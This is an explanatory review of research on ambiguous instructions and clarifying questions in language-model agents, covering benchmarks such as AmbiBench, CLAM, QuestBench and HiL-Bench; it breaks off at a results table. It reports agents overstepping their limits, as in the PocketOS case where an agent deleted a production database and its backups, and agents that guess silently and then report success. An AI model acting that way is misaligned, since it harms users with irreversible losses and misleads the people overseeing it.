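# Ambiguous instructions and clarifying questions in language-model agents

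## What makes an instruction ambiguous, and what an agent can do about it

People instruct language models in ordinary language, which leaves things out. A developer who types "delete the old log files" may want to delete every log file older than 30 days, or only those older than a year. Both readings are reasonable, and the developer hasn't said which one they mean. Researchers study whether a model detects this kind of ambiguity, what it does next, and when it should ask the user a clarifying question, which is one whose answer would narrow down what the user wants.

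The user's intent is the outcome the user wants, including any unstated limits. For example, a developer may assume that the company's audit logs will stay where they are and never think to say so. An instruction is underspecified when it omits, or states too vaguely, something the system needs to know to carry it out.

That system is often an agent, a language model that acts through tools over many steps, for example by editing files or running searches. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies its context and tools and runs the loop of actions. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this loop for a coding agent in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*. The model proposes a shell command, a file edit or a call to another service, and the harness runs it and returns the result. This repeats until the turn is complete.

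### Why a wrong guess costs more when the agent acts

If a chatbot misreads the log-file request, it prints the wrong command, and the developer can notice the wrong number of days and correct it in about a minute. An agent that makes the same mistake runs the command and deletes eleven months of logs that the developer wanted to keep. Ji and colleagues study this problem in operations work, where agents act on live systems and one command with too wide a scope can drop a database or lock an account, with no clean way to undo it. They cite a 2026 incident at PocketOS, in which an agent was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, but nothing in the instruction enforced that limit. The agent deleted the production database and its volume-level backups, and car-rental businesses that relied on the system could not operate normally.

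Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *LHAW* that an agent that silently fills in a missing parameter may build a whole workflow on that guess, over dozens or hundreds of further steps. If the guess is wrong, the mistake can be hard to see from outside. When an agent deletes the wrong files, for example, the command returns no error, the folder is smaller, and the agent reports that it has finished.

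A harness can restore human review by making a person approve each action, but this helps less than one might hope. Ji and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Anthropic that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may deserve approval, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness, but Anthropic gives approval fatigue as a reason for offering a more automatic mode. An approval prompt also displays a command, and the developer has to notice that the "30" in it was the agent's own choice.

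### Task ambiguity

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) defines a task as ambiguous when more than one task fits the instructions or labelled examples the model has received. The paper separates this from an ambiguous input to a clear task, and gives the example of working out whom "her" refers to in "the nurse handed the doctor her phone". The task is clear, but the sentence does not contain enough information to do it. The same would be true of the logs if the developer gave a precise order to delete everything older than 30 days and one file had a damaged timestamp. The agent would know what the developer wants but not whether that file qualifies. With "delete the old log files", the agent does not know which task is meant, even if every timestamp is intact.

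Examples can be as ambiguous as words. Suppose the developer deletes two files by hand and tells the agent to carry on in the same way. Both files were two years old and very large. "Delete what is old" and "delete what is large" fit the demonstration equally well, so the agent can't tell from it whether to delete a small old file.

The same thing happens in training, on a much larger scale. Tamkin and colleagues count shortcut learning as a form of task ambiguity: an image classifier can get all its training pictures right by detecting a watermark, when its makers wanted it to recognise the object. Goal misgeneralization is the version in which a model learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one in new situations. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists this among the reasons its models may not behave as the company wants, since a model can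 give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons. A user's answer to a question during one task does not correct the learned goal, so some researchers design scenarios before deployment to test which of the possible goals a model has learned.

### Kinds of gap

*HIL-BENCH* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) sorts the gaps that stop an agent into missing, ambiguous and contradictory information. Information is missing when a value the agent needs appears nowhere in its materials, as when someone asks for a count of "quick pit stops" in a racing database and no one has said how many seconds count as quick. A request is ambiguous when it has several valid readings that lead to different results. For example, "countries in the Middle East" means different countries to different people. Information is contradictory when it cannot all hold at once, as in the paper's example of a user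 who requests statistics about schools in northern California and then names schools in the south. A developer would create the same kind of conflict by writing "delete all logs older than 30 days and keep everything from this year" in October.

Missing and ambiguous information overlap. Elfeki and colleagues classify the undefined "quick" as missing information, but "early days of the platform", which could mean almost any period, as ambiguity. The "old" in the log-file request could be called ambiguous, because the word has several readings, or missing information, because nobody supplied a cutoff date. Usage also differs between papers. Pu and colleagues reserve "underspecification" for missing information that makes a task unsolvable, and use "semantic ambiguity" when each reading leads to a complete but different answer. In practice, a missing password is hard for an agent to miss because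 it tends to stop the work, while a vague word lets the agent continue because every reading of it yields a command that runs.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead classifies gaps in an instruction by what they concern: the goal (the final state or product the user wants), the context (which objects, sources and tools the work involves) or the constraints (what the agent may do, what it may access and what it must preserve). Each of these can be ambiguous or missing, which gives six cases when the scheme is applied to the logs.

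| Gap in the | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Sort out the old log files": delete them, compress them or summarise them? | "The log files are in this folder", and no request |
| Context | "Delete the old log files": older than 30 days, or than a year? | "Delete the logs from the nightly job", with no clue to where that job writes them |
| Constraint | "Leave anything sensitive alone": does that include the record of customer logins? | Nobody mentions that the audit logs must stay |

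Here, the cutoff for "old" belongs to the context because it identifies the files. Pu and colleagues instead put thresholds and filters under constraints, one of their four headings (goal, constraint, input and context), so "list top customers" has a constraint gap until someone defines "top". The narrower sense of constraint, a limit on what the agent may do, has a clear advantage because it isolates the gaps that an agent can miss and still finish the job. In an example from *Just Do It!?* (2025), a user asked an agent to share some notes with a person the user knew only slightly, but did not specify an access level. The agent left the setting at "Full Access". The recipient got the notes, so the task was complete as worded.

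Some gaps in an instruction become visible only as the agent explores. "The log files" may seem clear until the agent opens the server and finds three folders of logs, one of them belonging to another team. Elfeki and colleagues build their tasks around gaps of this sort, which an agent will miss if it asks all its questions at the start.

### Candidate intents

We can picture the agent as holding a list of possible intents, each with a probability. For the logs, the list might contain "older than 30 days", "older than a year" and "left over from the old server". New information shifts these probabilities. The 30-day reading becomes more likely if the developer complained earlier that the disk was nearly full, and the one-year reading becomes more likely if a policy file requires the company to keep logs for a year.

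Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, give this picture a precise form with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence:

$$P(\text{intent} \mid \text{message}) \propto P(\text{intent}) \times P(\text{message} \mid \text{intent})$$

The agent multiplies its previous probability for each intent by the probability that a user with that intent would write this message, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the developer, again in October, adds "but keep the ones from this spring". Someone who wanted to delete everything older than 30 days would be unlikely to write that, so the probability of that intent falls sharply.

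Nobody can list every intent a person might have, so in the system of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues a language model approximates the full set by proposing a few candidates, written as sentences, and scoring how well each one fits the conversation. If the developer meant the files from the old server and that reading is not on the list, the rule will spread all the probability over wrong answers and may give one of them a high probability. The system can revise its candidates as the conversation continues, though presumably something has to hint at the missing reading first. This account is a standard for what a sensible agent would do, and it does not imply that any particular language model keeps such a list internally.

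### What the agent can do

When an instruction still has more than one plausible reading, the agent can guess, look for the answer in its environment, ask the user, or take a reversible step and report the assumption behind it.

Guessing is often the right choice, though this literature tends to criticize it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues argue that acting at once makes sense if the agent is nearly certain of the intent or if the user can easily correct the result. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, likewise tells them to assume that users want roughly what an average reasonable person would want, and to avoid trivial questions. Asking a developer to confirm that "log files" excludes the source code would be one such question. Guessing is dangerous when nobody notices it. *ClarEval* (2026) uses the term "silent failure" for a coding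 agent that acts on the likeliest meaning of a phrase without saying so, for instance by treating "clean up" as an order to drop every row of data with a missing value. A reading that is probably right is good enough for writing a draft, but an agent should be more certain before it deletes anything.

Looking up a missing fact makes sense when the agent has access to it. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a customer who wants a later flight. One agent usefully asks what the customer prefers, but also asks for a ticket number it could have found with its own tools. Another retrieves the reservation and the available flights but never finds out what "later" means to this customer, and books the wrong flight. A third handles the request correctly by asking about the preference and checking availability and eligibility itself. Li and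 colleagues propose that an agent should ask the user when different readings of the goal lead to different next actions, and check the world when the next action would remain uncertain even if the goal were settled.

They also ask the user first, reasoning that what the agent needs to look up may depend on the goal. For the logs, it seems better to look first, since listing a folder takes almost no time and changes nothing. If the listing shows no files between 30 days and a year old, both readings cover the same files, and the agent can go ahead without knowing which one the developer meant.

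Asking is reasonable when only the user has the answer, the readings lead to different actions and a mistake would have serious consequences. But Pu and colleagues note that questions interrupt the user, delay the work and erode trust when they pile up. OpenAI adds that a stream of trivial confirmations could train users to approve everything. An agent under-asks when it guesses where a question was needed, and over-asks when the answer was available elsewhere or did not matter. The wording of a question also matters. *ClarEval* describes agents that detect a problem and respond with "Can you provide more details?", which leaves the user to work out which details. A question that names the options, such as "Should I delete everything older than 30 days, or only files older than a year?", takes one word to answer.

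Researchers seldom have a real developer available to answer the agent's questions, so most use a simulated user, which is a program, usually a language model, that answers in place of a person. Pu and colleagues' simulated user has the complete task description and answers only questions about the details they removed. For comparison, researchers run the same task in a full-information condition, where the agent gets every needed detail from the start.

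The agent's remaining option is to take a step it can undo. In OpenAI's example, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the recommended reply offers to archive them instead, so that the user can recover any that should have stayed. OpenAI also recommends backups and dry runs (which list what a command would do without doing it) before any irreversible action. In the log-file example, the agent could move everything older than 30 days to an archive folder and tell the developer which cutoff it assumed. It could also delete only the files older than a year, which count as old under both likely readings, and leave the rest until the developer replies.

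Sources disagree about whether stating an assumption is enough. OpenAI accepts a safe guess if the agent states its assumptions. *ClarEval* counts "I will assume the data is sorted" as a failure, because the agent has invented a condition instead of asking about it. Much of the disagreement goes away if we consider whether the user can still correct the assumption when they read it. A developer can do so if the agent has only moved files to an archive folder, but after a permanent deletion the stated assumption only explains what happened.

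An agent can't always take a reversible step, and a reversible step may not do what the user wanted. For example, the agent cannot unsend an email. If the developer wanted to free disk space, moving logs to an archive folder on the same disk doesn't help. A backup protects the developer only if the agent can't also destroy it by mistake, and at PocketOS the backups were lost along with the database.

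## Can models tell what was meant, or notice that they cannot?

An agent must notice that an instruction leaves something open before it can ask a question, look something up or fall back on a reversible step. If it doesn't notice, it guesses without saying so. Researchers have tested language models on this since about 2020, mostly with short text problems that involve no tools.

The tests measure three abilities. Given "delete the old log files", a model may infer the intended cutoff from other evidence, such as the developer's earlier requests. It may flag the request, recognizing that the cutoff is unclear. It may also name the missing fact, which is the age at which a file counts as old. A model that flags a problem but can't name the missing fact can ask little more than "Can you provide more details?" In the results, models that are good at one of these abilities are not consistently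 good at the others.

Nearly all the models in these tests date from before 2025, so their scores don't describe models from 2026. The way the tests separate one ability from another is still more useful than the scores.

### AmbiBench: inferring the task

Tamkin and colleagues built a benchmark called AmbiBench in which they could set the amount of ambiguity exactly. Every item is a short sentence, and the model has to label it X or Y. One feature of the sentence decides the label, but each sentence has two features that could be the deciding one. The six features come in three pairs:

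| Example sentence | The label may depend on | Or on |
|---|---|---|
| "The duck is in the canyon" | whether the subject is a human or an animal | whether the place is indoors or outdoors |
| "She is in the museum with the rabbi" | whether the leader is religious or secular | whether the pronoun is "he" or "she" |
| "The student was not in the hotel lobby" | whether the subject is a proper noun | whether the sentence contains a negation |

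An informative instruction identifies the feature, for example "Output 'X' if the sentence contains an outdoor location and 'Y' otherwise". The uninformative version puts the words "category withheld" where the feature should be. (Replacing those words with a nonsense noun, "wug", made no difference to the two models that Tamkin and colleagues checked.)

One experiment tested whether models use the instruction. The model saw two labelled sentences that differed in both subject and place, such as a hawk in a canyon labelled X and a director in a museum labelled Y. It then had to label a sentence that mixed the two features, such as a hiker in a meadow. The hiker gets an X if the label depends on whether the place is indoors or outdoors, and a Y if it depends on whether the subject is a human or an animal. Both rules fit the examples, so the model needs the instruction to choose between them.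 Each model received 720 prompts with each kind of instruction. People recruited online saw the same text, 51 in one condition and 33 in the other.

When the category was withheld, people and many of the models scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The exception was negation, where participants got every item right without being told the feature, perhaps because a "not" stands out more to people than to models. People presumably resolve many vague requests this way, relying on a shared sense of what matters, without any evidence in the request.

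With the informative instruction, participants were perfect on five of the six tasks. Two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. Both were large and had been trained on human feedback, in which people write or rate example responses. The other models did relatively poorly at following a one-line instruction. They included davinci, which had 175 billion parameters but no such training, and smaller models that had been trained this way.

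### What a perfect learner would score

The other main experiment withheld the category throughout and supplied up to 20 labelled examples. The model or person guessed the label of each sentence in turn and saw the correct label after each guess. For comparison, Tamkin and colleagues calculated the score of a Bayesian oracle, an idealized learner that performs at chance until the examples are sufficient to identify the task and perfectly after that.

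The oracle's score is easy to calculate if each sentence's two features come from independent, fair coin flips. Before any example, four rules are possible, since the label may follow the subject or the place, and X may go with either value. Labeling the sentence about the duck in the canyon X leaves two rules, "animals are X" and "outdoor places are X".

A second example separates these two rules only if it changes one feature and keeps the other, like a duck in a museum or a critic in a canyon. A horse in a meadow is X under both rules, and a critic in a museum is Y under both. So each example after the first has an even chance of settling the matter, and after $n$ examples

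$$P(\text{still ambiguous}) = 2^{-(n-1)}$$

The oracle is always right when the task is settled and right half the time when it isn't, which gives an expected accuracy on the next sentence of

$$\left(1 - 2^{-(n-1)}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2^{-(n-1)} = 1 - 2^{-n}$$

That is 50% after one example, 75% after two, 94% after four and 99.9% after ten. If a learner still makes mistakes after about ten examples, the ambiguity is not a plausible explanation.

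A learner can beat this oracle. While the examples still fit both rules, the rules give the same label to half of all new sentences. A learner that used this would be right on those sentences and would guess on the rest, for an accuracy of $1 - 2^{-(n+1)}$, or 75% after a single example. So a learner can often produce the right letter without knowing which task it is doing, which affects how to interpret an AmbiBench score.

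### Who came close

The best model, text-davinci-002, did significantly better than the 96 human participants as the number of examples grew, which Tamkin and colleagues hadn't expected. The participants scored about as well as Jurassic-1 Jumbo, which has 178 billion parameters, and OpenAI's curie, which has 6.7 billion. Every model did considerably worse than the oracle.

Size alone did not explain the ranking. Curie reliably beat davinci, which is about 26 times larger. Training on human feedback helped a great deal at davinci's size but made curie worse. Only models that were both large and trained on human feedback beat the participants.

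The comparison with people needs care, and Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling the result superhuman. Most participants spent four to eight minutes on the task and didn't appear to be guessing, but labelling sentences for 20 rounds is tedious, and their attention may have drifted.

Tamkin and colleagues suspected that training on human feedback helps a model work out an unstated task because the feedback data contained some ambiguous instructions accompanied by examples, so the model had already been trained on similar problems. They tested this by fine-tuning davinci, or training it further on a small dataset, with 272 ambiguous examples from four of the six tasks, then testing it on the other two. It caught up with text-davinci-002 and appeared to do better over the first eight examples. A control model, fine-tuned on the same kinds of sentences but with only one feature varying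 so that the task was never in doubt, did not improve at all.

The control is the most persuasive part of this because it rules out the explanation that the model had simply got used to the format. It also suggests that practice with ambiguity carries over to features the model has not practised on. It doesn't prove that the same thing happened in OpenAI's feedback training, since the company never released that data. The held-out tasks also share the templates' overall design, so the model didn't have to generalise very far.

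In a more practical example, Tamkin and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 two commands that create storage buckets on Amazon's cloud service. Both were for people with Japanese names, and both put the bucket in a Japanese data region. The next request was for someone with a name such as Margaret Richards. The model could infer from the examples that it should always use the Japanese region, or that it should choose a region to match the name. It sometimes did one and sometimes the other, and it chose a different region far more often for white American names than for Indian or Greek names. After one more example with a name of the same national origin as the one in the request, it was nearly perfect on that group. A user might easily overlook the wrong region in a long command.

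### Doing the task without being able to name it

After the 20 labelled sentences, Tamkin and colleagues also asked the two best models to name the withheld category. The models had just been performing the tasks very well, but they named the category correctly only some of the time for religious leaders and proper nouns, and they struggled with the other four features. For example, they answered "animals" when the labels depended on outdoor locations. These checks were small, with 10 answers per feature for one model and 20 for the other.

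Suppose an agent has worked out from a few demonstrations which logs to delete, and it tells the developer its rule before deleting anything. If that description doesn't match what the agent will do, the developer could unknowingly approve the wrong deletions.

AmbiBench also gives models no way to express doubt. They must answer X or Y every time, so a model that recognises that the task is ambiguous gets the same score as one that guesses without noticing. Testing whether models flag ambiguity requires a different format.

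### Questions with more than one answer

*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) uses questions that people had typed into Google. One of them, about when the first Harry Potter film came out, has two answers in Wikipedia, though it seems to have only one: 4 November 2001 for the London premiere and 16 November for the release in cinemas. The system has to return every plausible answer, each with a version of the question edited as little as possible so that only that answer fits. Paid annotators did this for 14,042 questions, and over half of those in the development and test sets had several answers.

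The score is called F1 and combines two rates. Precision is the share of the system's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct answers that it found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A system that gives one correct answer to a question with four has perfect precision but poor recall. The best system of 2020 scored 35.9 out of 100 on the test set and 26.0 on the questions with several answers. In a sample of 20 of its partly correct outputs, 15 gave only one answer. It scored only 6.3 on a stricter measure that credits the right changes to the question's wording, as explaining how the answers differed was much harder than listing them.

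People found this difficult too. When Min and colleagues scored annotators against each other on the development set, the F1 was only 60.8, because people often find a second reading only after some searching.

The most direct evidence on flagging comes from a weaker system that judged whether a question was ambiguous without reading any Wikipedia pages. It was right 67% of the time, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 60%. It also invented distinctions when it proposed clarifications. Asked where *Snow White and the Huntsman* was filmed, it produced separate questions about filming in 2017 and during the first season of the television series, although the question was about a film that came out in 2012.

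### Models that could flag but didn't ask

*CLAM* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2022) reports far better results with ambiguity that is visible in the wording. The researchers made a vague copy of each of 200 trivia questions by replacing a name with a pronoun or a specific term with a general one. For example, "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" The ideal system answers the original and asks who "she" is in the copy.

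CLAM first shows the model a few questions labeled as ambiguous or not, adds the new question, and measures the probability that the model assigns to "True" as the next word after "This question is ambiguous". If that probability is high, CLAM prompts the model to write a clarifying question. A simulated user with access to the original question replies, and the model then answers.

In the main score, a correct answer counts as 1, or as 0.8 if the model asked for clarification on a question that was already clear. The results for text-davinci-002 on the mixed set were:

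| Method | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer as usual | 34.3% |
| Tell the model to ask if the question is ambiguous | 37.5% |
| Always ask | 48.3% |
| CLAM | 54.4% |

The second row is surprising because the model could reliably separate vague questions from clear ones when the prompt posed that as a separate task. Yet when Kuhn and colleagues simply told it to ask about ambiguous questions, it rarely did, and its accuracy rose by only three points. They conjecture that its training data contained few conversations in which anyone asks for clarification. A user would have seen the model answer almost every question, with no sign that it could tell which ones were ambiguous.

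CLAM's lead over always asking comes almost entirely from the penalty for unnecessary questions. Without it, always asking scores 53.5% and CLAM 54.8%. Kuhn and colleagues admit that their penalty value of 0.8 is arbitrary, though CLAM led at every value they tried. How much an interruption burdens a user is a separate question, as is how to turn a model's uncertainty into a decision to ask.

Kuhn and colleagues also found that the model that was better at detecting ambiguity was worse at asking about it. They judged by hand whether each clarifying question asked for the right thing. Text-davinci-002 did so on 84% of the trivia questions, and at other times it repeated the vague question or asked for something unrelated. The older davinci was worse at detecting ambiguity but reached 97%. The result is tentative because it rests on 100 labelled examples per model and one set of judges, but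 it is evidence against the idea that a model that detects more ambiguity will also ask better questions.

### Why flagging results differ so much

CLAM worked well on questions like "Where was she born?", while Min and colleagues' classifier barely beat its baseline. The difference is probably due mostly to the questions. A reader can tell from the wording alone that "she" refers to no one in particular, but has to know about a film's premiere to see that the film has two release dates.

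*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity that is detectable from the wording alone from ambiguity that depends on knowledge. If someone asks "Who won?" with no context, the only sensible reply is a general request for detail. When the ambiguity depends on knowledge, a good clarifying question can offer the user specific interpretations to choose from. The log-file request contains both kinds. The word "old" is vague in itself, but an agent would need to look at the server before it could ask whether "the log files" includes the other team's folder.

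*CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of ambiguity, using about 12,000 queries in eight categories. Each query is labelled as ambiguous or not, and the ambiguous ones come with a clarifying question. Some contain a term with two meanings ("the source of Nile" is also a board game). Others mention something unfamiliar to the model, or leave out who, when or where, as in "How many goals did Argentina score in the World Cup?", which doesn't specify the year. The model has to classify each query as ambiguous or not.

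The best model tested was ChatGPT, in its GPT-3.5 version. Its accuracy averaged 54.3% across several prompt styles, not much better than chance. Asking it to reason first raised this to 57.4%. Worked examples often made it less accurate, and they helped only when there were about 12 of them. The open models, from the Llama 2 and Vicuna families, scored lower still because they tended to call most queries ambiguous, including clear ones. As agents, they would have asked too many clarifying questions, whereas the OpenAI models in CLAM almost never asked any.

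Every model did poorly on pronouns in CLAMBER, although pronouns had posed little difficulty in CLAM. ChatGPT got 50.8%. The likely reason is that CLAM's vague questions contain a pronoun or general noun where the clear ones have a name, so a model can do well by checking for a missing name. That check would not help with CLAMBER's pronoun items, which Zhang and colleagues drew from paired sentences in which the verb can determine whom the pronoun refers to. CLAM's high detection scores may therefore partly reflect how easy its vague questions were to spot.

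### The AmbiBench sentences again, with a different question

One class of queries in CLAMBER reuses the AmbiBench material. A critic in a restaurant is labelled X, a butterfly in a river is labelled Y, and the model must label a boar in a theatre without being told which category determines the label. Zhang and colleagues call this a contradiction, though by Tamkin and colleagues' terms it is an ordinary ambiguous task. This time the correct response is to flag the problem and ask whether the category is humans or indoor locations.

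ChatGPT was right on 38% of these items, well below chance, and 82% of its errors were ambiguous queries that it classified as clear. An earlier OpenAI model with similar training had beaten human participants at working out the hidden feature from a series of examples. The comparison isn't exact because the models differ, but a model may not have to detect that other tasks were possible to be good at picking a likely one. ChatGPT's errors are what one would expect if it settled on one task too early.

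Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may be responsible, because it pushes the model to respond to every query. If so, the training that helped models infer the task also made them less likely to flag ambiguity. Neither paper tests this. Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model, which was also trained on human feedback, scored 63% on the same category, so the effect can't be simple.

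### From flagging to a useful question

Researchers usually score writing a clarifying question separately from detecting the ambiguity. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023), which presents a dataset of 5,653 ambiguous questions, treats detecting the ambiguity, writing the question and using the answer as three tasks. Zhang and colleagues had people judge whether each of the models' questions would help resolve the ambiguity. They judged that 50.5% of ChatGPT's questions would help on average, and 53.3% with the best prompt.

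They then went through 400 of its failures, 50 from each category. When a query left out a who, what, when or where, about half of the bad questions asked about the wrong aspect. For example, given "Suggest me some gifts for my mother", the model might ask which shops are nearby instead of what the mother likes. When a query contained an unfamiliar name or a word with two meanings, the bad questions were more often too vague to be useful or asked for something the user had already said.

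All of these scores depend on someone's view of what makes a good question. The user in the gift example might care more about price than taste, in which case a question the judges marked as a failure would have been the useful one. A proper test of whether models can name the missing fact needs problems where that fact is beyond dispute.

### QuestBench: exactly one missing fact

Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, constructed such problems. Each has a target to work out, some known values, and rules that connect them. Janet had some eggs and ate one. How many does she have now? With $y$ for the answer, $x_0$ for the eggs at the start and $x_1$ for the eggs she ate, the rule is $y = x_0 - x_1$ and the only known value is $x_1 = 1$. The problem is underspecified because the rules and known values don't determine $y$. A missing fact $x$ is sufficient if learning it would settle the answer:

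$$\text{rules} \wedge \text{known values} \wedge \text{Known}(x) \Rightarrow \text{Known}(y)$$

Each incomplete problem in QuestBench can be solved once a single missing fact is supplied. The model has to choose, from a list, a question that asks for such a fact. In the problem about Janet, it should choose the question about how many eggs there were at the start. It should not choose the one about how many she ate, which the problem already states, or answer that no question is needed. The score is the percentage of problems on which the model chooses correctly, so no judge has to decide whether a question sounds helpful.

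Two of the four sets use school mathematics, one in words and the other as equations. In the logic set, the task is to determine whether a person called Alice has some property, given rules such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn". In the planning set, the task is to find the shortest way to rearrange a stack of blocks when the starting position is only partly known. Some planning problems are already complete, and for these "No questions needed" is the right choice.

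Li and colleagues ran their tests between June 2024 and March 2025. On the equations, the strongest models chose correctly more than 94% of the time. OpenAI's o1-preview did best on logic, at 49.9%, and an experimental Gemini 2.0 model did best on planning, at 47.3%. A conventional program that searches through the possibilities to a depth of ten steps gets 99.8% on logic and 93.9% on planning.

Li and colleagues tested whether the models were failing simply because they couldn't do the logic. They supplied the missing fact, had the models solve the completed problems, and kept only the cases where a model solved at least one completed version. All 1,150 logic problems passed this filter for GPT-4o, yet it chose the right question for only 27.4% of them. The filter is lenient because the answers are true or false, so a model that guesses has a good chance of passing. In planning, where guessing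 is less likely to work, the same filter raised the best score to 53.8%. Being able to solve a problem helps a model find what is missing from it, but is evidently not enough.

### Naming a gap without noticing it

The multiple-choice format makes it more or less obvious to the model that something is missing. Li and colleagues therefore also ran a version that mixed complete and incomplete problems and asked the model to solve each one or answer "not sure". The table compares the two abilities for three models, which were given no worked examples and were not asked to reason first. The "flags" columns give the F1 score for "not sure", and the last row shows what a model would get by answering "not sure" at random at the correct overall rate.

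| Model | Equations: names | Equations: flags | Logic: names | Logic: flags | Planning: names | Planning: flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 97% | 22 | 37% | 61 | 47% | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 65 | 30% | 57 | 8% | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 30 | 27% | 36 | 24% | 1 |
| Random "not sure" | – | 43 | – | 42 | – | 42 |

The contrast is clearest in the equation problems, where Gemini almost always picked out the missing fact when it had to choose a question. When it could give an answer instead, it did worse than random labelling at flagging incomplete problems. In planning, the three models said "not sure" on 0.7% to 4.6% of the problems, although 41.8% were incomplete.

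The higher logic scores may be misleading. About 42% of the problems in that mixture were incomplete, so a model that answered "not sure" every time would have perfect recall, 42% precision and an F1 of 59, only two points below Gemini's 61.

Across models and problems, flagging and naming were only weakly related. Li and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.09 for logic, 0.11 for planning, and between 0.26 and 0.29 for the two mathematics sets.

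Some of the failures depended on the prompt. When Li and colleagues had the models reason in writing before answering, GPT-4o's flagging score on the equations rose from 30 to 84 and Claude's from 65 to 97, but Gemini's fell from 22 to 12. Written reasoning hardly helped any of the models with planning. Li and colleagues suspect that the planning problems were too hard for the models to detect gaps in their own knowledge, and they cite earlier evidence that training on human feedback makes models overconfident.

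The newest model in these results dates from January 2025. Models have since become much better at long chains of reasoning, so a current one might well do far better on the logic and planning sets. It's harder to guess whether it would also answer "not sure" more often, because in these results the models that were better at solving problems weren't reliably better at flagging uncertainty.

QuestBench tests only part of what an agent has to do. Each problem is missing one fact, and Li and colleagues point out that accuracy on such problems is an upper limit on accuracy when several facts are missing, since the agent must get through the earlier questions before it reaches the last one. The benchmark also supplies the candidate questions, about 38 on average in the logic set, and always includes a correct one. When a developer types "delete the old log files", the agent has to think of asking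 how old the files must be.

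## Do agents ask when they meet a gap during a task?

An agent may be twenty steps into a task before it needs a detail that nobody supplied. To study what it does then, researchers need tasks with gaps they know in advance, and most create them by removing information from complete tasks.

Researchers start with a task that agents can already solve, such as a bug report that comes with automated tests for the fix. They remove one or more facts, give those facts to a simulated user, and run the agent on the incomplete task with and without a tool for questioning that user. They also run it on the original task, which is the full-information condition. Suppose an agent solves 90% of the original tasks, 5% of the incomplete tasks without the tool, and 30% with it. Removing the facts lowered its success rate by 85 percentage points, and asking recovered 25 of them. Poor coding can't explain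 the other 60, because the agent could do the work when it had the facts.

### How HiL-Bench plants its gaps

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, April 2026) applied this method to 300 tasks. Half are programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of real problems from large software projects. The other half come from BIRD, where the agent must turn an English question into a query in SQL, the standard database language. Elfeki and colleagues chose tasks on which top models with full information reached a pass@3 of about 90%, meaning they solved about 90% of the tasks in at least one of three independent runs.

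Human annotators who knew the field then planted three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in all. Of these, 42% are missing information, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. In one database task, the agent has to find a school's "overall" rating, but the data has seven rating columns with similar labels. In another, it has to find "overcrowded" schools without a definition of the word.

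Each gap had to meet seven criteria. It had to be realistic, grow out of the existing task, make a correct result impossible while it stayed open, and have exactly one right answer. The agent also had to be unable to find that answer in its materials, guess it, or deduce it from the answer to another gap. Annotators therefore couldn't use gaps that a common default would fill, such as how often to retry a failed connection, since a programmer may reasonably try three times. They could use a missing timeout that had to be an exact number of milliseconds. Every task also went through five or six rounds of human review.

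HiL-Bench tasks had to pass two automatic checks, both run with models. Reference models could pass a task no more than 5% of the time without the question tool, which showed that the missing information was necessary. At least one model also had to come close to a 90% pass rate when given all the answers, to show that they were sufficient. A model that fails a HiL-Bench task has therefore most likely not obtained all the missing information.

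An agent can notice most of the gaps only after it has started the task. To confirm this, Elfeki and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, the database tasks and the question tool but no access to the databases or their documentation. It asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 63% when it had access. The drop was smallest for contradictions, since the conflicting statements often both appear in the request.

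### Scoring the questions

The simulated user in HiL-Bench uses an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to check whether each question targets one of the planted gaps. If so, it returns the stored answer, and otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Broad questions count as irrelevant, and a question that covers two gaps gets the answer to only one. When Elfeki and colleagues compared the model's decisions with human labels, it had 97% precision and 91% recall, so it rejected some questions that it should have accepted.

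These replies also yield a score for the agent's questions, called Ask-F1. Precision is the share of its questions that address a gap, and recall is the share of the gaps it asked about. Ask-F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, the same formula as AmbigQA's F1.

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which hit different gaps. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, which gives an Ask-F1 of

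$$\frac{2 \times 0.08 \times 0.80}{0.08 + 0.80} \approx 0.145$$

An ordinary average of the two rates would be 44%, which would make flooding the user with questions look workable. An agent that found the same four gaps with four questions would score 89%. Both agents would still fail the task, because one unresolved gap is enough to spoil the result.

Ask-F1 doesn't measure whether an agent can recognise when it has no need to ask, because every HiL-Bench task contains at least three gaps. It also counts any question outside the planted gaps as wasted, even one that a careful colleague might ask.

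*ClarEval* lowers an agent's score for making an assumption, even a stated one. HiL-Bench has no such penalty, and an agent that makes assumptions scores worse only because the planted answers are so hard to guess.

### The first results

Elfeki and colleagues tested four models from early 2026. In the table, "agent decides" means the agent had the question tool and had to judge when to use it.

| Model | Tasks | Full information | Agent decides | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
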